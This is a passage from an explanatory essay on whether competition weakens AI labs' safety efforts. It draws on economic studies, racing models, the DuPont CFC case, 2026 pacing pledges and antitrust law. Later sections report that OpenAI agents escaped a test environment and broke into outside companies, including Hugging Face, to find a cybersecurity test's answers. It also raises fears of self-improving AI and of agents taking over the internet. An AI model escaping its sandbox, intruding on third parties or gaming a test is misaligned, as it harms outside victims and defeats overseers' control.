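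Credit ratings are a more disputed case. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay, and investors use the ratings for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated this business, but a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch had grown at different rates. Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to bond prices and predicted default less well. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, firms that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as sound. When Fitch's share was high, they were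 only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where default was hard to predict. Accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch had grown, which suggests that the ratings themselves had become worse. One explanation they offer is that an agency protects its reputation because it expects that reputation to bring profits later. If a new rival reduces those future profits, the agency has less reason to risk annoying a paying client. An incumbent's existing profits can therefore encourage honest work, even though they also discourage innovation.

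Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute this. After correcting for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Their result undermines the claim that competition inflated ratings, but it does not by itself explain why ratings became worse at predicting default.

Garages and rating agencies are both inspectors, so these studies apply most directly to the outside organisations that test AI models. If a lab can choose and pay its own tester, having more testers could make the tests more lenient. The studies are less informative about the labs, because labs make the product and could suffer from an accident themselves.

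### Airlines and the effect of low profits

Airlines are closer to AI labs in this respect, because a crash hurts the airline as well as its passengers. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7.4% lower. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

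That estimate is only marginally significant. The link is stronger when Rose compares each airline with itself over time, so good management alone cannot explain it. The effect was largest among small airlines, and large ones showed no clear effect.

Competition could make flying more dangerous by reducing profits and leaving airlines less money for maintenance and training. Rose did not measure competition directly, but she found no increase in accident risk after the government deregulated the airline industry in 1978. Federal safety rules stayed in force, so airlines were competing under a common minimum standard.

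Rose also examined less serious incidents. Each additional point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents among small airlines, but higher margins were associated with more reports among large ones. She warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents, and the same could be true of AI labs.

Financial trouble can lead a firm to spend either less or more on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* presents a model in which the effect depends on what is most likely to bankrupt the firm. A firm threatened mainly by poor sales spends too little on safety, while one threatened mainly by the cost of an accident may spend more than a financially secure firm would. In AI, a lab that could lose its investors by falling behind next year has more reason to hurry than one whose main worry is a lawsuit.

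### When competition improves safety

English hospitals show that competition can improve one aspect of a service while making another worse. In the 1990s, hospitals competed mainly on price, and buyers had little information about quality. *Competition and quality*, by Propper, Burgess and Gossage, found that more competition went with more deaths from heart attacks, although waiting times fell. Hospitals seem to have reduced waiting times, which buyers could easily see, at the expense of quality of care, which was harder to see.

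A later reform fixed prices centrally, let patients choose their hospital and gave them information about quality. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper studied 162 hospitals and found that competition now saved lives without raising costs. Patients were less likely to die where they had more hospitals to choose from.

Broader evidence also suggests that competition makes companies behave better. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises a study in which firms facing stronger competitive threats committed less misconduct, spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Misconduct also fell in industries where large tariff cuts suddenly brought in foreign competitors, which is useful evidence because firms did not choose the cuts. Firms that misbehaved did worse in the market afterwards, but only if customers had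 competitors to turn to.

Insurers can reward safety too. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Because insurers pay for much of the damage, they gain from safer cars whichever manufacturer sells them, so buyers can trust their ratings more than a manufacturer's own claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, concedes that insurers rarely cooperate in this way.

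Much of the difference between these cases comes down to whether the customer would suffer the harm and can judge the quality before buying.

| Market | Who suffers if quality is poor | Can the customer judge it? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | The public | Yes, but the customer wants a pass | More lenient tests |
| Credit ratings | Investors, while issuers pay | The issuer wants a high rating | Less accurate ratings, disputed |
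| English hospitals, 1990s | Patients | Poorly | More heart-attack deaths |
| English hospitals after reform | Patients | Better, from published information | Fewer deaths |
| Airlines after deregulation | Passengers and crew | Poorly | No visible rise in accidents |

Airlines do not fit the pattern perfectly. Savage notes that safety is arguably the most important quality of a flight, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly. Regulation and the cost of a crash may keep them careful even though passengers cannot compare their safety. Workplace injuries are also an imperfect fit because workers are not customers, though a dangerous employer may have to pay higher wages and insurance premiums.

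The evidence on pollution, which mostly harms outsiders, is also mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites one study in which firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, and later work that contradicts it. The paper also points out that safety research is largely a fixed cost. If additional rivals reduce each firm's sales, each has less revenue over which to spread that cost.

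Overall, these cases fit the earlier argument that competition encourages AI companies to prevent everyday accidents but not rare catastrophes.

### Testing time and safety staff at AI labs

Many experts believe that competition makes AI more dangerous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest expected severity. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions, and a 5% to 10% chance with practical precautions. The survey defined this risk as a race that makes unsafe releases more likely, so the experts were judging how much harm such a race would do. Their answers cannot confirm that competition makes unsafe releases more likely.

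There is little direct evidence from the labs. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, compared with months for earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were not discovered until two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

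Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can cover in a day what once took a team weeks, so the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of effort. But automation helps little with dangers nobody has thought to test for, and people may need time to discover them.

OpenAI's staffing record is also suggestive. In July 2023, the company promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Leike's account is first-hand, but OpenAI moved other members of the team to new roles, so the episode does not show how its total safety staff changed.

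### Commitments that depend on rivals

Some labs' safety policies say that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

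In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic went further than most labs by promising to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. In May 2025, the policy led Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. But a 2024 version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

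In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. The revised policy separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It would still consider delaying development, but mainly if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

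Anthropic mainly argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also gave reasons less related to rivals. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had not introduced the rules the company had hoped for, and a single company could not realistically achieve some of the strongest security measures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone, and denied that the company was giving in to commercial pressure.

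Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, welcomed the plans for more openness but saw the change as a sign that safety methods were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive, and the new policy makes it easier to continue in that situation.

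Anthropic's revision is the best-documented case of competition weakening a lab's safety commitment, because the company itself gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason. It is weaker evidence about safety effort, because Anthropic could abandon a promise to stop and still spend more on safeguards, and it might not have kept the old promise under a serious test. The racing models also support the argument that one lab's pause achieves little, so the revision could be a sincere response to competition as well as a convenient one.

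### Why the labs' record is hard to interpret

The main difficulty in measuring competition's effect on safety effort is that rivalry, model capabilities and safety spending have all risen together. More capable models need more safeguards, and richer labs can afford them, so safety budgets could grow even if competition was holding them back. Suppose a lab used 10 of its 100 units of computing power for safety in 2023 and 30 of its 600 units in 2026. Its safety effort would have tripled but halved as a share of the total. Neither figure shows how much computing power the lab would have used for safety without rivals.

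The emissions study could compare garages that had customers to lose with fleet garages that did not. No frontier lab is similarly sheltered from competition, and there are too few labs for differences between them to average out.

Researchers could instead look for events that suddenly increased the competition a lab faced without changing its own models, much as the tariff cuts increased competition in other industries. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was close to such an event for the American labs. If those labs disclosed how much time, staff and computing power they had planned to use for testing the models they were about to release, and how much they used, researchers could see whether DeepSeek's release had led them to cut back on testing.

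## When does a profit-seeking rival choose to hold back?

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves little, partly because each lab sets its pace once and cannot respond to the others. Real rivals watch each other, so if one slows down or speeds up, others may do the same. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model these reactions in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

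### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A year at full speed adds 1 to a firm's capability. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and society's preparations, rises by a fixed amount g each year. Since g is less than 1, the capability of a firm at full speed rises faster than the threshold.

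A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above the threshold. It can then strike at any time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is roughly the chance of disaster per year, and it can grow as the leader moves further above the threshold. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

A year of development at full speed raises a firm's profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Neither firm has an old product to protect. A firm waits only because a disaster would end its profits, and it resumes development as safety advances.

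Suppose α is 12%, β is 6% and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 12 − 6 = 6% a year. If both pace themselves to stay level with the threshold, profits grow by 3% a year and there is no danger. Pacing therefore costs each firm 3 points of growth, and both are better off pacing if the hazard is above 3% a year. In symbols, the condition is

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

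Now suppose that one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, it gives up half of its own 12% and still suffers the full damage from its rival's progress. Slowing down then costs 6 points of growth, so it pays only if

λ > (1 − g)α

These two cutoffs produce three outcomes:

| Hazard in the example | What is stable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
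| Below 3% a year | Only racing | Both firms earn more by racing |
| 3% to 6% a year | Racing or pacing | Each firm prefers to pace only if the other does |
| Above 6% a year | Only pacing | A leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not |

The example assumes the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold as valuable to the firms as it is under the growing one.

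Below the lower cutoff, the firms race because they both want to, not because they distrust each other. Either firm can secure at least the value of a joint race by racing, whatever the other does, so no promise or threat can make it pace forever. But the firms count only their own lost profits. Both firms in the example would accept a hazard of 2% a year, which adds up to a one-in-three chance of disaster over 20 years, while a society that would lose much more than two companies' profits might not accept it.

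Even above the upper cutoff, firms may have waited too long for a pause to be worthwhile. If they are far above the threshold, pausing means years of lost growth while the danger continues. With a 10% discount rate and a 4% hazard, two evenly matched firms in the example would pause only if safety could catch up within about two years. With an 8% hazard, the limit rises to a little over six years.

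Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 3% and 6% to 1.2% and 2.4%. Patience doesn't affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, but when the hazard grows with distance, more patient firms are more willing to pace because the worst dangers of a race come late.

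In the pacing equilibrium, the leader also gives up its lead, because the firm that is behind races until it draws level, and then both firms move at the threshold's speed. In one of the paper's numerical examples, with a hazard between the cutoffs, a leader slows down and lets its rival catch up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Even this small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising firm refuse to slow down first.

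### When expectations decide the outcome

Between the two cutoffs, the same firms facing the same danger can end up either racing or pacing. In the example, with a 4% hazard, permanent pacing is worth 14% more to each firm than permanent racing. Both firms may know this and still race, because each expects the other to race.

Some AI leaders have described their own position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper, with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach.

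In the middle region, the threat of a race can sustain pacing. Each firm keeps to the threshold's speed as long as the other does, and races forever if the other breaks away. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But a firm can only respond to racing it can detect, and AI companies use systems internally before they release them, so a rival could break away without being noticed at first.

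*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this as a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. A capability becomes visible to rivals, and starts to earn money and create danger, only when a firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before its rival can react, and keeps that lead when both firms race afterwards.

The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. In the example, it is more than five years if the hazard is 4%, but less than one year if the hazard is 3.2%, just above the lower cutoff. In an industry where profits, danger and discounting all moved ten times as fast, these limits would be about six and a half months and five weeks. Pacing can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, but no amount of openness can sustain it if the hazard is below the lower one.

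Firms in the middle region could therefore gain by letting others see their unreleased systems. The paper suggests that having outside evaluators, such as METR's, work inside the companies could shorten the delay.

Better monitoring doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay, and each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a very dangerous technology, with a hazard that would bring disaster within a year in 63% of cases if its rates are yearly. If news of a stop takes two years on average, their formulas give these results:

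| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Neither firm ever stops |
| About 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop together at once, or never |
| Above about 17% | Two willing firms are increasingly unlikely to race forever |

When firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first is safer because a willing rival will soon follow. But each firm also loses less by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. When each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being willing to stop, they can stop together if the news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, but not if it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years. If it takes less than about seven months, one firm can risk stopping first. Where trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make firms less likely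 to stop.

### What the model leaves out

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. AI companies disagree about the hazard, and the less worried one may determine how fast both move. Suppose one firm in the example believes the hazard is 2% and the other believes it is 4%. The first will race whatever happens, and the second, knowing this, will race too. The second would slow down alone only if it thought the hazard was above 6%, and only while it was ahead, because its restraint would no longer reduce the danger once its rival overtook it.

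In the model, safety also advances by itself, at no cost to the firms. In practice, AI labs do much of the safety research themselves, and some of it may require advanced models. Slower development could therefore slow safety progress, though it could also speed it up if the labs moved staff and computing power to safety work.

The most important omission for the AI race is entry by other developers. Two firms that slow down together need to trust only each other. If a third developer were close behind, each would also have to consider whether that developer would slow down once it caught up.

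### How DuPont came to support limits on its own product

The American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. It had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in 1974, when two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light.

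*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont at first asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research, and warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

The United States banned most CFCs in spray cans in 1978, but the main European producers could keep selling them. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and were left with too many factories, so for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed further limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance to oppose them. New scientific estimates then made the danger look smaller, and DuPont stopped funding its research on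 substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. That September, DuPont came out in favour of a worldwide limit on emissions, arguing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective." A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

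DuPont still resisted going further. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, turned down a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. In a letter quoted in *Du Pont*, by the campaign group Greenpeace, he wrote that the evidence did not yet point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions." Later that month, an international scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere. Within a week of the report, DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs completely.

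### Science, regulation or profit?

DuPont said that it had followed the science. Its reversal in March 1988 supports this, since it came within days of new evidence. The more important change, in 1986, is harder to explain this way. In its statement that September, DuPont still maintained that measurements showed no persistent change in total ozone and that current emissions posed no immediate danger. Its scientists' calculations gave it a reason to oppose further growth in emissions, but the evidence alone did not require a treaty.

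Expected regulation better explains DuPont's support for the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company's environmental manager believed strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. The spray can ban had already restricted American producers but not their European rivals. DuPont preferred an international limit to a faster phase-out in the United States alone, and its support depended on assurances that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

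The third explanation is that DuPont expected to profit. CFCs had become a poor business, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and were hard for smaller companies to make. Customers would not pay those prices as long as they could buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont had patented a process for making a leading substitute in 1980, and the head of its CFC division spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market."

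Some accounts go further and suggest DuPont supported the treaty because it already had substitutes ready. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes. The number was low and flat until 1987, then rose steadily. The treaty increased these patents by about 400% relative to patents mentioning similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, or by 135% using a more cautious method. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, we would expect them to have filed many patents immediately after the signing, but they did not.

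Dugoua's evidence counts against a secret breakthrough, but because it covers the whole industry, it doesn't rule out that DuPont expected to be better than other firms at developing substitutes. The company knew which chemicals were promising and had the engineers to make them. In 1986 it estimated that substitutes could be on sale in about five years, given enough incentive.

The three explanations are compatible. Fear about the ozone layer made regulation likely, and DuPont wanted any regulation to apply to its competitors too. The prospect of selling substitutes made such a rule attractive as well as tolerable. Science mattered most for the timing, especially in 1988, when the company was already moving towards substitutes.

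DuPont's expectations were only partly right. Electronics manufacturers, who bought DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC, switched to water-based cleaning and other methods instead of waiting for a new chemical. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe still conclude that alliances of "the green and the greedy" can form, because some firms gain more than others from a rule that protects the public.

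Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, DuPont did not face a shared loss that would have made it careful, because a thinner ozone layer would have harmed the public much more than the company's business. Regulation made the danger to the public a threat to DuPont's profits. The case is therefore better evidence that a firm will accept a common rule than that it will hold back without one.

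### Four conditions for restraint

The model and the DuPont case together suggest that an incumbent is more likely to hold back under four conditions. The firm must expect to share in the loss from a disaster, either directly or because the law makes it pay. Others must be able to see whether it is holding back. There must be few enough producers for each to influence the rest, and newcomers must face the same limits.

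| Condition | CFCs in the late 1980s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | Mainly through regulation | Yes for the worst catastrophes, but companies disagree about the risk |
| Visible conduct | Producers reported their output | Released models are visible, internal ones mostly are not |
| Few producers | Fewer than six major ones | Three leading American labs, with many followers |
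| Newcomers bound | Largely, through trade restrictions | No |

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the first condition. A disaster that ended the industry would hit every lab, whoever caused it. But many lesser harms, such as a fraud or cyberattack that someone commits with a lab's model, would fall mostly on people outside the lab. For those harms, labs are in much the same position as DuPont before governments threatened to act.

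AI labs also lack DuPont's prospect of a more profitable substitute. A lab that slows down can keep selling its existing models, but these lose customers quickly if rivals' models keep improving. To gain from a safety rule as DuPont hoped to, a lab would need either lower compliance costs than its rivals or customers willing to pay much more for a safer model.

The number of producers depends on which developers are counted. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. An agreement among the three would cover today's frontier but not the developers most likely to reach that level next.

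### How followers weaken restraint

Those developers are not far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

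The gap may be wider for some dangerous capabilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The British government's AI institute had found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

If the leading labs stopped, a follower 93 days behind that maintained its pace would catch up in about three months. If the labs slowed to half speed, it would take about six months. After that, the labs would still be giving up profits, but their restraint would no longer keep the most capable system below the safety threshold.

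This estimate may be too short because some followers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation, and would have less to copy if the leaders stopped releasing new models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of American limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation.

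An open-weight developer makes restraint harder even if it never overtakes the leaders. Once it publishes a model, other companies can build on that model without repeating the work, so the number of potential rivals grows. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and because the developer cannot recall the model, slowing down later would not undo the risk.

To deal with newcomers, members of the Montreal Protocol limited trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it and threatened to ban products made with CFCs. A new producer could not simply set up in a country without limits and sell to members. Anyone can copy an AI model across a border for almost nothing, so a similar rule for AI would have to restrict something that newcomers need and cannot easily copy. Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate, though export limits designed to keep one country behind do not require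 anyone to slow down.

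## Can AI companies agree to slow down, and may they lawfully do so?

No American law limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a slowdown depends on what companies choose to do, alone or together. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab stopped, because none could be confident that the others would (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

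### From a petition to a public pledge

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic expected to slow down or stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

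On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were looking there for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for a deliberate slowdown, since competitive pressure kept any one lab from slowing alone. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy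 Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause but wanted one to be possible.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar flaws could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

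He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. With current models, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The case for pacing depends heavily on this claim, as do the results of Gan's model.

Amodei proposed that every lab give outside evaluators, such as METR's, the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check whether the lab kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. He also proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, which he said would need government support for legal reasons, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

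*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how three rivals responded to the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared, and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the labs needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. In the posts Berkowitz quotes, none of them named a speed, a starting date or an event that would trigger a slowdown.

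### A lawsuit and an accord

On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would give subscribers less for their money.

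The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for regulation, or for an exemption from the antitrust laws, which protect competition. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. The dispute is therefore partly about who should decide whether to slow down AI development.

On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models during training and use, including for signs that they are breaking into outside systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor. An independent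 committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so it leaves the race unchanged in Gan's model. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as complete. The accord could still make a slowdown easier to arrange, because auditors already working with a lab could later check its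 speed too.

### Delays that labs chose alone

OpenAI paused training for a second time in September after its agents had again escaped from a test environment, Fortune reported on 26 September. Two days later, it stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said in a television interview that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model".

Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed failures, so they are weak evidence of whether the company would slow down before one. OpenAI has promised to stop development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk. Several outside experts told Fortune that the July breach may have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

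On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. It was not responding to an accident. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

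*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's reply to Amodei, called his essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. The group estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. A small effect is plausible because the other labs kept going and Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, which could improve the delayed training run. Amodei could still be right about the cost, since a company can lose customers in six weeks even if its delay hardly changes when the first dangerous system appears.

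The delay looks more like caution than an attempt to protect profits from Anthropic's existing models, since those models would soon lose customers to rivals anyway. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But a delay planned to end in January is weaker evidence of caution than one that lasts until the model passes a published test. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could confirm how it used the time.

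### Why an agreement to slow down is legally suspect

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering any justification.

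An agreement between AI labs to delay releases can hurt buyers, much as an agreement between producers to limit supply does by raising prices. Suppose two labs each charge $20 a month and would both have released a better model in March. If they agree to wait until September, a subscriber pays $120 for six more months of the old model, and neither lab risks losing that subscriber to the other's better model.

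Felstead argues that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement of this kind. A court might still apply the rule of reason. Felstead cites the 1984 case on televised college football in support of the strict rule, but the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason in that case because a sports league cannot exist without some cooperation between rivals. The Court still struck down the limits on broadcasts.

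Antitrust law's ban on collusion covers only actual agreements, so companies may slow down at the same time if each decides for itself. But a court can infer an agreement, even if nothing was signed, if one company proposes a plan and its rivals knowingly go along with it.

The subscribers' lawsuit depends on this point. Musk, Altman and Hassabis publicly endorsed a competitor's proposal on the day it appeared. But sharing an opinion is different from agreeing to act on it, and Amodei had written that joint limits on speed would require government support. To collect damages, the plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies' conduct caused them a loss. They might point to Anthropic's later delay, though Anthropic described the delay as its own decision.

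Private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, the companies would owe $360 million instead of $120 million. The largest AI companies could afford that, but Felstead suggests their lawyers would worry more about years of litigation, follow-on suits and state attorneys general, who may sue even if the federal government does not.

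Government encouragement offers little protection. In the 1930s, American oil companies jointly bought up surplus gasoline to support its price and argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that such informal approval gave them no immunity. Trump's signature on the accord would therefore not protect the companies if their regular meetings on safety standards turned into talks about release dates.

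### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition benefits the public, so a defendant may argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition is dangerous.

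This is awkward for the labs, because the economic case for pacing is largely that competition is dangerous. They would have a better chance arguing that customers cannot judge whether a model is safe, so a shared test would improve competition by helping them compare products. That argument is hard to apply to an agreement to postpone models that customers want.

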